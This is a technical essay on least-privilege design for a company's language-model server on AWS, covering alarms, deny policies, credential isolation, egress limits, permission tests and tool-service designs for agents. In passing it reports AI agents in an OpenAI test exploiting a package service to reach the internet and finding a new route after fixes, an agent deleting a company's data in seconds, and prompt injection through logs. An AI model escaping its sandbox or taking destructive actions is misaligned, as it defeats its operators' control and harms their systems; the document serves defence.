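Axelsson's example was a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. A detector that caught every attack could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. He doubted that detectors could raise so few false alarms while catching at least half of attacks. He also expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

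This calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because it treats every call separately. If the 198 true alarms all come from one identity within ten minutes, software can group them into a single incident that stands out from 500 alarms scattered across the day. A team can also find the harmless programs that cause most false alarms and exclude them.

Grouping works less well against an attacker who expects it. The attacker Sysdig observed changed IP addresses with every request and spread the work over many identities. Grouping also takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes detection useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. But the intruder can keep working while a team waits for more evidence, and eight minutes may be enough to gain control of an account.

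People can also dismiss a correct alarm because the activity looks normal for that system. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its internal network. Responders traced the scan to a test of hacking ability that asked agents to attack software, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), this was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

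METR had a similar problem. Its evaluations use models heavily, and its staff were used to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. When the thief's usage caused more of these errors, they didn't stand out.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Late detection is still useful if the company can repair the damage. It can shut down machines, delete user accounts an attacker created, change passwords and restore altered weights from a clean copy. If the worst an intruder can do is waste a few hundred dollars, an alarm the next morning may be good enough.

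Copied data is different because the victim often cannot undo the exposure. The attacker in Sysdig's case collected secrets, source code, logs and internal files. The victim could replace the secrets, but it could not undo the exposure of the rest. The same is true of customer conversations and private model weights.

The attacker also looked through results from IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that can list unused permissions and resources open to outsiders. These lists help administrators decide what access to remove, but an attacker can use them to plan the next step. They are much less useful to an attacker if administrators have already removed that access.

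Deleted data may also be unrecoverable if the backups are deleted too. At the software company PocketOS, an AI agent deleted data in nine seconds, as a later section describes. None of the log deliveries or threat alerts in the table above could reliably have reached anyone in that time.

The case for removing a permission is strongest when it allows permanent harm. METR divides its own controls this way, with tight barriers around private models and confidential information, and looser controls for public models so that researchers can work easily. The stolen key was under the looser controls. The theft cost a lot of credits, but METR found no leak of sensitive data.

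### Access that the service needs

A team can't remove the permissions a service needs to do its job. A model server, for example, has to read the model's weights. The company's 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, so an intruder could copy it out in about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. That would be serious for a developer that keeps its weights secret.

An alarm may help if the copy takes 19 minutes. If the alert takes 15 minutes, the team has just under four minutes to stop the transfer and keep part of the model from being copied, which realistically requires an automatic response. At 10 gigabits per second, the copy takes 112 seconds, less than the average delay Cox measured for the log alone.

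Logs may not show the theft of model weights. CloudTrail records reads of stored files only if the company has configured it to log data events. Once the weights are on the server's disk, an intruder can copy them without making any cloud API call, so the company has to watch or limit outgoing traffic, which the next section covers.

OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its test environment, where some tests needed to install software packages. It therefore gave agents access to an internal service that supplied the packages. The agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. After an alert on 5 July, OpenAI revoked a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted what agents could request from it. But it couldn't remove package access completely, and on 8 July the agents found another way out.

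A restriction can also be weaker than its designers believe. METR ran a public tool for searching its evaluation results, and by default the tool could read only public data. An outside security researcher found a bug that exposed unpublished results, and METR then discovered that someone had accidentally put sensitive model outputs in the same database. Attackers had probed the tool that spring, although METR found no sign that they had found the bug. A team therefore needs some detection even for access it thinks it has removed.

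### Roles that are too strict

Strict roles sometimes block access that a server needs. Suppose an administrator starts encrypting the weights with a new key and forgets to give the server's role permission to use it. New servers can't start, so a surge in traffic could cause an outage. If a hospital depends on the service, an hour's outage could do more harm than an intruder was likely to do.

Removing a permission the server needs can also indirectly create the broad role the company was trying to avoid. An engineer who has to fix the resulting outage quickly may give the role full access and forget to remove it.

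These are good reasons to test a strict role before relying on it, but not to leave every permission in place. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people quickly notice a mistaken refusal. Adding the missing permission may then take only minutes.

The objection also has little force against removing permissions that no model server uses, such as editing its own role or deleting logs. The harder cases are permissions the service might need once a year, during a recovery. A company can give these to a separate emergency identity that the running server can't use. If that is impractical, it is reasonable to keep the permission and set an alarm on its use, because such rare use should cause few false alarms.

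### Misuse of an allowed action

Narrow permissions don't stop someone from misusing an action that the service is supposed to perform. The thief who stole METR's key used it to call models, which was its intended purpose. An intruder in a model server can read conversations as they pass through and send users false answers, and cloud permissions can't block this without also blocking normal service.

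A cap on usage can help when restricting the types of action a key allows can't. METR had no spending limit because it wasn't paying for the credits, and it says there was no way to set one on that kind of key at the time. It now sets spending alerts on keys where possible, monitors for unusual use and gives credentials shorter lifetimes. A hard limit would contain the cost better than an alert, because the provider would refuse further calls without anyone having to decide whether the usage was suspicious.

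The right spending limit depends on normal use. A small company in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, until someone ran up more than $82,000 on its stolen key in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). A hard limit of $500 a month would have prevented nearly all of that without affecting the company's usual work. METR's normal use is so large and irregular that a limit high enough for its evaluations might still have let the thief take a lot.

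For misuse within such limits, a company has to rely on detection, despite the false alarms.

### Refused requests as alarms

Removing access also makes detection more accurate. Once the company has narrowed its model server's role, a healthy server should never try to assume another role or change a function's code. If the server tries, AWS refuses the request, and the refusal in the log is a sign that something is wrong. Under an administrator's role, the same request would succeed and look like any other permitted call.

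Suppose, for illustration, that a bug in the server's software causes a refused request on one day in 100, and that an attack comes on one day in 1,000 and always causes at least one refusal. If the team groups each day's refusals into one alarm, it gets about ten false alarms and one true alarm in 1,000 days. About one alarm in 11 is then real, compared with one in about 2,500 for the detector above. A team can properly investigate 11 alarms in almost three years, but not 500 a day.

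Sysdig's case shows that real attackers make requests that get refused. Besides the two administrator roles, the attacker tried to assume roles in accounts outside the victim's organisation. Two of the account numbers were `123456789012` and `210987654321`, which Brucato and Clark suspect a language model made up. No properly working model server would send such a request.

In that attack, an alarm at the first refusal would probably have come too late to prevent the escalation, because the attacker could still replace the function's code two minutes later. If the victim had removed the permission to change that code, the attacker would have had to keep looking for another way to escalate, and the same alarm might have come in time.

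Reliable alarms also make an automatic response practical. On AWS, a GuardDuty alert can trigger a Lambda function, which could cut off the suspicious server. This would be impractical with 500 false alarms a day, because the function would keep cutting off healthy servers. With one alarm every few months, the company might accept it. The function should isolate only the affected server at first. Otherwise, an outsider who can make one server send a forbidden request could take the whole service offline.

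| Action | Can the company take it away from the serving process? | What an alarm would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a function's code | Yes | An intruder or a serious mistake |
| Reading the weights from storage | Yes, if a loader reads them instead | With a loader, an intruder or a mistake; otherwise, often just a new server starting |
| Sending data to outside addresses | Often, but not if requests depend on outside services | If blocked, an intruder or a mistake; otherwise, it depends on the address and amount |
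| Answering requests | No | Unusual volume could mean theft or a popular product |

A careful intruder can avoid refusals by first finding out what the role allows. The user in Sysdig's case could read settings across the account, which helped the attacker find roles and functions to try. A model server doesn't need to read those settings, and an intruder without that permission has to guess more often. But an intruder who wants only the conversations on the server can take them without making any request that AWS would refuse.

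Decoys, such as those that Tracebit sells, can catch some of these intruders. For example, a company can leave a fake credential on the server and set an alarm to go off when someone tries to use it. An intruder who searches the disk may find the credential and try it. No program or person has a legitimate reason to use it, so an alarm is very likely to be real. The alarm will not go off if the intruder ignores the credential and only copies conversations.

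## Enforcing the limits and testing that they hold

An engineer can undo the protection of a narrow policy in one step by attaching administrator rights to the model server's role during an outage. The company therefore needs further limits that this engineer can't change, and tests that show when a limit has stopped working.

The example is still the 70-billion-parameter model on SageMaker, with network isolation on. Suppose its role is called `llm-70b-server`.

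### What each layer adds

| Layer | What it adds | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The role's own policy | Grants the few actions the service needs | Anyone who can edit it |
| Permissions boundary | Caps what the role's policy can grant | Anyone who can remove it, and some grants in a bucket's policy |
| Organization-level deny policy | Blocks actions for a whole account, including its administrators | Service-linked roles, and actions nobody thought to deny |
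| Policies on the bucket, key and image registry | Control access to one resource, including from other accounts | Misuse by an identity they admit |
| Separate account for serving | Leaves little for an over-broad permission to reach | Access that other accounts grant to it |
| Network conditions | Make stolen credentials useless elsewhere | Calls from the server itself |

A permissions boundary is a second policy on the server's role. It grants nothing, but the role can't do anything the boundary leaves out. If the boundary lists only the actions the server needs, the server can't delete logs or pass roles even if an engineer grants it those permissions by mistake. Only identity administrators should be able to remove the boundary.

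AWS's main organization-level deny policy is the service control policy (SCP), which applies to whole accounts. Changing an SCP requires access to the organization's management account, which the engineer shouldn't have. SCPs don't restrict the management account, so the company shouldn't run the server there. They also don't restrict service-linked roles, so SageMaker's service-linked role can keep managing network interfaces even when an SCP forbids everyone else from doing so.

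A separate account for the model server may be the most dependable layer, since it doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake. A role that can read every bucket in a shared account can read the payroll exports, but if the account holds only the model, its image and its logs, the role can read nothing else unless another account grants it access. This setup adds one more account to administer and requires some cross-account permissions for the release pipeline.

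A bucket policy can limit the damage from stolen credentials by using the condition `aws:SourceVpce` to block any read that doesn't arrive through the company's private connection to S3. An attacker who copies the credentials to a laptop then can't read the weights, but an intruder on the server still can. The condition also blocks legitimate users outside that connection, such as an administrator using AWS's web console, so the company should try it on a test bucket first. It could also block SageMaker if SageMaker checks the model's files from AWS's own network, which only a test deployment will show.

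The role's trust policy can also include a condition. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* recommends using `aws:SourceArn` to let SageMaker assume the role only on behalf of resources in the company's own account. For inference, AWS warns customers not to limit this value to one model or endpoint.

### How the layers combine into one decision

AWS first looks for a matching deny statement in any applicable policy, and a single one is enough to refuse the request, as AWS (2025) explains. Without a deny, the request still needs to be allowed by several layers. For a role using most resources in its own account, the rule is roughly:

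allowed = no deny AND O AND (I OR R) AND B AND S

O is true if the organisation's policies allow the request, I if the role's own policy allows it, and R if the resource's policy allows the role. B is true if the boundary allows the request or there is no boundary, and S is true if the session policy allows the request or there is no session policy. A session policy is an extra limit that a program can set when it assumes a role.

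After the engineer's mistake, the role's policy allows `logs:DeleteLogGroup`, so I is true. The boundary doesn't list that action, so B is false and AWS denies the request.

A bucket's policy can grant a role in the same account access that the role's own policy lacks, so a reviewer who reads only the role's policy will miss it. If the bucket belongs to another account, both policies have to allow the request.

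The boundary also has gaps. It doesn't limit a grant if the bucket's policy admits a particular session of the role instead of the role itself. It also doesn't limit a grant if the policy admits everyone (`*`) and then uses the condition `aws:PrincipalArn` to narrow this to the role, although that looks equivalent to naming the role. The company should name the role directly and use a deny statement for anything that must never happen.

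Encryption keys are an exception to the rule that either policy can grant access, because the key's own policy must allow it. AWS's usual key policy allows access for the whole account, so who can use the key depends on each identity's policy. If the company names the server's role in the key policy instead, that policy becomes an independent check on who can read the weights. The key policy must also name an administrator, or nobody will be able to manage the key.

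Google Cloud adds up the grants on the organisation, folder, project and resource, so a team can't use a bucket's settings to take back access granted on the project. Deny policies override grants, but they attach to the project or above and don't cover every permission. Google Cloud's principal access boundaries limit which resources an identity can reach, whereas AWS permissions boundaries can also limit its actions.

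Azure adds up grants in a similar way. Its deny assignments override grants, but customers can't write them directly; Azure creates them through features such as deployment stacks. Azure Policy, a separate product, can block requests to create or change a resource in a way that breaks a rule, but it doesn't stop an identity from reading a file. On Azure, the company would have to rely more on narrow role assignments and a separate subscription.

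### Deny statements for the 70-billion-parameter model

The company's SCP for its serving account makes four rules:

- The server's role may do nothing outside a list of 13 actions.
- Only the release pipeline may write or delete model files.
- Only the access administrator may change the server's role.
- Nobody may create a model with network isolation off.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
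    {
      "Sid": "ServerCeiling",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": [
        "ecr:GetAuthorizationToken", "ecr:BatchGetImage",
        "ecr:BatchCheckLayerAvailability", "ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer",
        "s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket", "kms:Decrypt",
        "logs:CreateLogGroup", "logs:CreateLogStream",
        "logs:DescribeLogStreams", "logs:PutLogEvents",
        "cloudwatch:PutMetricData", "cloudwatch:DescribeAlarms"
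      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"ArnEquals": {"aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/llm-70b-server"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyReleaseWritesModels",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/*",
      "Condition": {"ArnNotEquals": {"aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/model-release"}}
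    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyAdminChangesServerRole",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:AttachRolePolicy", "iam:PutRolePolicy",
        "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary",
        "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/llm-70b-server",
      "Condition": {"ArnNotEquals": {"aws:PrincipalArn":
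        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/access-admin"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "IsolationRequired",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "sagemaker:CreateModel",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"BoolIfExists": {"sagemaker:NetworkIsolation": "false"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

`NotAction` in a deny statement blocks every action except those listed. This is safer than naming the classes of permission a server should never hold, because it also blocks actions AWS adds later. In the last statement, `IfExists` also applies the denial to requests that omit the isolation setting.

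An SCP never grants permissions, but the account still needs one that allows actions. AWS attaches this SCP by default, and removing it would block every ordinary identity in the account.

The third statement doesn't stop someone from editing a shared policy that is already attached to the role, since that doesn't count as changing the role. The first statement would still limit the server to its 13 actions, but it doesn't limit which buckets the server may read, so the separate account and the bucket policies have to do that. Anyone who can act as `access-admin` or `model-release` can bypass the rules that exempt those roles, so the company has to guard both.

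### Keeping credentials away from the serving process

SageMaker's isolation gives the container no credentials. On machines that the company runs itself, it has to close each route separately.

The first step is to require sessions on the metadata service. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a machine can also be set to accept the older type of request, which doesn't need a session.

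The hop limit also keeps some code already running on the machine from getting the machine's credentials. It sets how many network hops the reply that opens a session may travel. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches programs running directly on the machine but not containers with their own network, which are one hop further away.

AWS's advice on the hop limit can mislead here. *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* recommends a limit of 2 for machines that will host containers, and some machines get 2 by default. The reason, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020), is that a limit of 1 breaks containerised programs that need the metadata. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* instead recommends 1 and warns that requiring sessions isn't enough.

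Datadog's recommendation suits a model server because the server should not use the machine's identity. On EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, that identity can attach network interfaces and look up information about the cluster, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*. The company should check the limit on existing machines, since wcarlsen (2026) found that some ways of creating an EKS cluster still leave it at 2.

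A hop limit of 1 doesn't keep a pod on the host's network from reaching the metadata service, because no extra hop separates them. It also doesn't stop an intruder who escapes the container. The company should forbid host networking for the model server and add a network rule that blocks the metadata address. On Kubernetes, such a rule works only if the cluster's network software enforces it, and it may not apply to pods on the host's network. The rule should block only 169.254.169.254, because EKS's newer way of giving pods their own credentials uses a nearby address.

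Even these controls work only if containers are properly separated. ECS, AWS's other container service, does not properly separate tasks that share a customer's machine. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) quotes AWS's warning that a container on such a machine may be able to access other containers' data. A narrow role for the model server is therefore of limited use if the release pipeline runs on the same machine. The company should run the server on machines that run nothing else, or use Fargate, where AWS isolates each task.

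Turning off the automatic Kubernetes token doesn't protect a second token that the team has mounted for cloud access.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

The 70-billion-parameter server needs no outgoing connections, and SageMaker's network isolation blocks them. A self-managed server may need a few, for example to a customer database. The company can run that server in a network with no route to the internet and allow traffic only to named addresses.

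If the server is allowed to connect to S3, an intruder could use their own AWS credentials to upload the company's data to their own bucket. The upload would pass through a firewall as ordinary S3 traffic. The server's role and its SCP wouldn't block it because the intruder isn't using that role. The company can stop this with a policy on its private connection to S3 that names the permitted buckets. AWS's *Permissions* illustrates this control.

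DNS lookups can also leak data. Many networks with no route to the internet still resolve internet names, and an intruder can hide small pieces of data in the names looked up. A resolver that answers only for listed names prevents most of this. Because each lookup carries little data, the leak matters more for passwords than for 140 GB of weights.

The server also has to send answers to its clients, and an intruder can put stolen data in them. Capping the rate of outgoing traffic slows the theft of a secret model. If normal answers never exceed 1 MB per second, a cap at that rate means copying a 140 GB model takes about 39 hours, compared with 19 minutes on an uncapped 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The delay gives people time to react to an alarm. The cap does little to protect customer conversations, which are small enough to copy in seconds.

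### The test procedure

Each test looks for a different mistake:

1. Compare the permissions the role holds with those it used in the past 90 days.
2. Simulate the policy for calls that should succeed and calls that should fail.
3. Make the forbidden calls from inside the container.
4. Search for indirect paths from the server's role to stronger roles.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at each deployment, and all of them every quarter.

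Simulation is quick and harmless because the provider only works out whether it would allow a request. But a simulator may leave out some policies, such as organisation policies with conditions or the bucket's own policy, so its result can be wrong for a real request.

Real calls test all the access controls at once, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the production container, `logs:DeleteLogGroup` would fail even if the role's policy allowed it, because isolation leaves the container with no network and no credentials. The company can test isolation in production by checking that the container can't reach the metadata service or any outside address, and that the endpoint still answers requests.

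To test the permissions, the company deploys the same image and policies in a staging account, without the rule that requires isolation. It fills this account with test data and makes these calls from the container:

| Call | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Read a file in `llm-70b/` | Success |
| Read a file elsewhere in the bucket | Access denied |
| Write a test file to `llm-70b/` | Access denied |
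| Read a test secret | Access denied |
| Delete a disposable log group | Access denied |
| Start a machine, in AWS's dry-run mode | Not authorised |
| Assume the release role | Access denied |

The first call has to succeed. Otherwise a broken network connection would make every forbidden call fail, and the test would appear to pass. The test also has to check the exact error. If the attempt to delete a log group returns "not found", AWS allowed the action but couldn't find the group, so the test has failed.

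These calls still don't test the backup layers, because the role's own policy would block them all. The company should temporarily give the staging role full administrator rights and repeat the forbidden calls. The boundary and the SCP should block attempts to write files, read secrets, delete logs, start machines or assume roles. The server may well be able to read the other file, because both layers allow `s3:GetObject`. Only a bucket policy would stop that, and the company can decide whether it needs one.

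The company can run a tool such as Principal Mapper to check that the server's role has no indirect path to any other role. It should also run the check in reverse, to find everyone who can change the server's code or assume its role. On EKS, Datadog names a free tool, the Managed Kubernetes Auditing Toolkit, that checks whether pods can reach the metadata service.

A release pipeline can run most of this in minutes and stop the release if a forbidden call succeeds. Permissions also change between releases, so the company should run the simulation and the path search daily.

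### A worked audit

Suppose the company audits the role after 90 days, when it has accumulated 24 permissions. SageMaker launched six containers in that time, and each downloaded an image with 12 layers and a model in 30 files. For simplicity, the table counts one read and one decryption per file.

| Permissions | Granted | Used | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the image | 4 | 3 | 84 calls | Keep three, test without `ecr:BatchCheckLayerAvailability` |
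| Listing and reading the weights | 2 | 2 | 186 calls | Keep |
| `kms:Decrypt` | 1 | 1 | 180 calls | Keep |
| Writing logs | 4 | 3 | Log lines arrive | Keep three, test without `logs:CreateLogGroup` |
| `cloudwatch:PutMetricData` | 1 | 1 | Metrics arrive | Keep |
| `cloudwatch:DescribeAlarms` | 1 | 0 | No calls | Keep for rollbacks |
| Managing network interfaces | 9 | 0 | No calls | Remove |
| `s3:PutObject` | 1 | 1 | 3 calls | Remove |
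| `iam:PassRole` | 1 | 0 | Never logged | Remove |
| Total | 24 | 11 | | Remove 11, keep 13, test removing 2 |

Removing every permission the role hasn't used would wrongly remove `cloudwatch:DescribeAlarms`, which SageMaker needs to roll back a bad update. It would also wrongly keep `s3:PutObject`, which lets an intruder replace the weights, because an engineer used the role to call it three times in the first week while saving debugging output.

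The 13 remaining permissions match the SCP's list. If both tests succeed, the role needs only 11.

The table is for companies that have turned on logging of file reads, and it covers only one role. An audit of the model server's role won't find an API key that someone left in the container image. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's customer incident response team, advises companies to catalogue an AI system's execution roles, API keys, service accounts and trust between services before an incident.

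### How the checks go wrong

The main weakness of usage records is that they can miss rare calls, such as reading alarms for a rollback. The company can list the events that trigger these calls and rehearse each event in staging during the 90 days, so that the calls appear in the staging account's record.

If a training job shares the model server's role, an auditor can't easily tell which permissions the server doesn't need. The record will show regular use of `s3:PutObject`, for example, so the auditor will probably keep it. Activity unrelated to serving, such as files written on days when no server started, is a sign that the role is shared. The two jobs need separate roles before an auditor can tell which permissions each one uses.

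Temporary grants tend to stay in place. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a fictional organisation that reviews a purchasing agent's broad permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses those permissions to approve payments. Engineers can find leftover grants by comparing the live policy with the copy in the company's code repository. On AWS, they can also write an expiry date into a grant as a condition, so that it ends automatically.

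A deny rule can cause an outage. In *How an IAM Request Actually Gets Authorized*, decodeops describes a program whose request for a report passes every authorization layer until a platform team adds an SCP that refuses storage requests without a second login factor, which a program can't supply. A deny rule can also block scaling. Suppose the company runs its own cluster and an SCP allows only one type of GPU machine. If that type runs out during a surge in traffic, the autoscaler asks for another and AWS refuses. The number of servers stays flat while traffic rises, and repeated refusals appear under the autoscaler's identity. The company should rehearse scaling with the deny rules in force, including the fallback machine types, and decide beforehand who may suspend a rule.

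Finally, a role can gain permissions without anyone at the company changing anything, because AWS updates its managed policies for every role that uses them. Comparing the policy text daily would reveal this. The company can avoid it by copying the text into its own policy, but then it won't automatically get permissions that a new SageMaker feature requires. That seems a minor drawback for a server with 13 permissions.

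### NIST's AC-6 control and current guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use and many companies adopt. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, control AC-6 (least privilege) limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access their tasks require. Its discussion extends the principle to system processes, so it applies to a model server. AC-6 also has ten enhancements, several of which match the company's checks.

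| Part of AC-6 | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Base control | Limits the role to the permissions it needs |
| (1) Authorize access to security functions | Lets only the access administrator change the role |
| (4) Separate processing domains | Runs the server in its own account |
| (7) Review of user privileges | Audits granted permissions every quarter |
| (9) Log use of privileged functions | Records changes to roles and model files |
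| (10) Prohibit non-privileged users from executing privileged functions | Denies the forbidden calls and tests them |

Enhancement 7 lets each organisation set its own review period. A company could satisfy the wording with a review every three years, which would leave a temporary grant in place for most of that time.

NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI. Its January 2026 draft (NIST, 2026) suggests that organisations consider giving inference services identities that nothing else shares, and restricting their accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. This is close to the design here, but the draft covers predictive AI, such as software that scores job applicants. A separate volume for generative AI is to follow. NIST planned to publish the first full draft by mid-2026, but in October the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems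 COSIS*, still had only the January outline. For now, a company that runs a language model has to apply AC-6 itself.

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published more specific advice on outgoing traffic, as part of voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate AI agents. The agencies recommend allowing traffic only to a strict list of addresses, through a monitored gateway, and watching closely any channel that could carry copies of model weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators should attack their own controls before relying on them, and check the address list again before restarting agents after an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Operators of a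 model server that runs no agents should expect the same of an intruder.

The Australian guidance, which agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends overlapping controls and regular audits for permissions that have drifted. It also advises keeping agents where they can't write to logs at all, which is stricter than the company's design. In that design, the server's role can add lines to its own log, but with isolation on, only SageMaker's software outside the container can use that permission. An intruder can therefore put false text in the server's output but can't send entries to the log service directly.

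## Giving an agent infrastructure tools without giving them to the model server

A model server should never hold permission to start machines, stop them or pass roles, but an agent that replaces broken machines or adds capacity needs such permissions. These requirements conflict only if the agent and the model server share an identity, and each can have its own.

The agent's model only outputs text, such as a request to replace a certain machine, and an ordinary program determines what happens next. So the model can run on a server with no cloud permissions while a different program carries out the request.

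### Where the credentials go

The safest arrangement uses separate programs under separate identities:

```
MODEL SERVER      no cloud credentials
      |
      |  text that requests a tool
      v
AGENT PROGRAM     may call the tool service and nothing else
      |
      |  function name and arguments
      v
TOOL SERVICE      narrow cloud credentials, checks every call
      |
      |  signed request
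      v
CLOUD PROVIDER
```

The tool service holds the credentials for a tool, checks each call and carries it out. It is ordinary code that accepts only a function name and a few arguments, and rejects everything else. A sentence planted in a log file may cause a model to request the wrong thing, but it has no effect on code that compares a machine's tag with a fixed value. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, on this division of labour: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions."

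An intruder in the model server could insert forged tool requests into the model's output, and the agent program would pass them to the tool service. The tool service can't distinguish these from requests the model actually generated, so it has to treat every request as possibly hostile. The intruder can only get the tool service to do what it would already do for the agent.

The separation fails if the agent program and the tool service share a machine. Any code on that machine can fetch its credentials, as AWS's *Identity and access management for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns, so an agent that writes and runs its own code could bypass the tool service's checks.

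The company has to write, run and protect one more service. It also has to avoid a circular dependency. If the agent uses the same 70-billion-parameter service that it repairs, an outage disables the agent just when the company needs it. The agent's model should run somewhere else, and people should still know how to make repairs by hand.

### Read-only diagnosis or changes

An agent that can only read metrics, logs and machine status can still do much of the work in an incident by finding the failed machine and recommending a repair for a person to carry out. An attacker who controls such an agent can mislead that person but can't stop a machine.

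Read access is also risky. Logs may contain customers' text or a password left there by mistake, and the attacker Sysdig observed used read access to find roles to try. Logs also often include text from outsiders, such as the contents of a failed request, so an attacker can use them for prompt injection. A diagnostic agent should read only the logs of the service it looks after, and it shouldn't be able to send what it reads to outside addresses.

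The company should first run the agent read-only for a few months and record what it recommends. The main argument against this is delay, since someone has to wake up and make each change. The repairs the agent recommends correctly nearly every time are good candidates for a tool.

### A fixed function or a command line

A general command line lets an agent attempt any repair, including ones nobody foresaw. But the credentials behind it must then cover all of those repairs, and the tool service can't easily tell what a command will do before running it. Searching commands for forbidden words is unreliable. AWS tightened its rule for package names in the AgentCore library, and BeyondTrust still got around it.

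A fixed function does one job, such as replacing one machine. The tool service can check each argument against a short list of allowed values, and its credentials need to cover only that job. However, someone has to write and maintain every function, and a new kind of failure won't have one, so the agent should hand that problem to a person.

Companies that already automate repairs can build on their existing automation. According to AWS, agents have been able to use Step Functions, its workflow service, as a tool since late October 2026. An engineer can write and test a repair workflow, and the agent only chooses when to start it. The workflow still runs under a role, whose permissions need to be as narrow as any other role's.

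The fixed function is the better choice for production infrastructure. A command line is reasonable in a test environment, as long as no credential there works in production.

### A reviewed proposal or direct action

An agent can also propose a change without making it. For example, it might edit the file that describes the company's machines and submit the edit for review. A release pipeline applies the edit once a person or a checking program accepts it, so the agent needs no permission to change the machines.

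*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a related design called plan-then-execute. A planner model writes out all the steps before the agent reads any outside data, a verifier can inspect the plan, and a separate executor carries it out. Text that the executor reads can't add a step, but it can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. If the plan is to summarise a web page and email the summary, an attacker who controls the page can influence the email.

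This protection is hard to keep in infrastructure repair because the right plan depends on what is in the logs. An agent that plans before reading them has to guess, but if it revises its plan afterwards, it may be following text that an attacker put there. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest having a second, quarantined model read untrusted data and pass on only structured results. A diagnostic model could do this by returning a machine's identifier and one of a few fault codes. An attacker could still make it return the wrong machine, so the tool service has to check that the machine is faulty.

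Review suits large, unusual or hard-to-undo changes, such as resizing a database, better than urgent, routine repairs. Testing a proposed change on a copy helps the reviewer. AWS has a preview feature that gives agents isolated versions of a production database for such tests, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

### Standing or per-task credentials

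A standing credential works at any time for the tool service or anyone who steals it. A per-task credential covers one job and then expires. On AWS, the tool service can create one by assuming a role with a session policy that only allows stopping one named machine, and the credentials can expire after 15 minutes. Someone who stole them could stop only a machine that the company was already replacing.

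The same idea applies to tools. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool for its current step. If one step adds up costs and the next emails the total, the executor shouldn't be able to send email during the first step.

The credential issuer must determine which permissions each task requires. If it grants whatever the agent requests, the credentials are short-lived but not limited to what the task requires. The issuer can also fail during an outage and block the repair, so the company needs an emergency identity that only people can use.

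Automatic renewal weakens the time limit as well. AWS's IAM Credential Broker gives programs short-lived tokens for outside systems without giving them the underlying secret, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* (2026). Once a user has approved access, the broker renews the tokens in the background so that the agent can finish its task. A stolen token soon stops working, but an attacker who controls the agent can presumably keep getting new ones.

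### The agent's own identity or the user's authority

If an analyst who isn't allowed to replace machines can send requests to an agent that is, the analyst can get a machine replaced by asking the agent, which makes the agent a confused deputy. AWS's rule for AgentCore prevents this by requiring that an agent's execution role have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the agent.

If several people share the agent, this rule limits it to what all of them may do. Let A be the permissions of the agent's role and P(u) those of user u. The rule requires

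A ⊆ P(u) for every user u who can invoke the agent.

Suppose three people can invoke it:

| User | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Read metrics |
| On-call engineer | Read metrics, replace machines |
| Administrator | Read metrics, replace machines, change the network |

The agent may then only read metrics, which makes it useless for repairs. The company could stop the analyst from invoking it, or pass the user's authority along with each request. With the second approach, the permissions for a request from u are

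A ∩ P(u).

If A contains reading metrics and replacing machines, the engineer can have the agent replace a machine, but the analyst can't. The agent can't use the administrator's right to change the network, because that right isn't in A.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* describes an AWS demonstration of this approach, in which sales and finance staff share an agent. Each request includes the employee's department, and the database returns only that department's records. For document collections, the application filters the results instead, and AWS recommends separate collections with their own access policies where stricter isolation is necessary.

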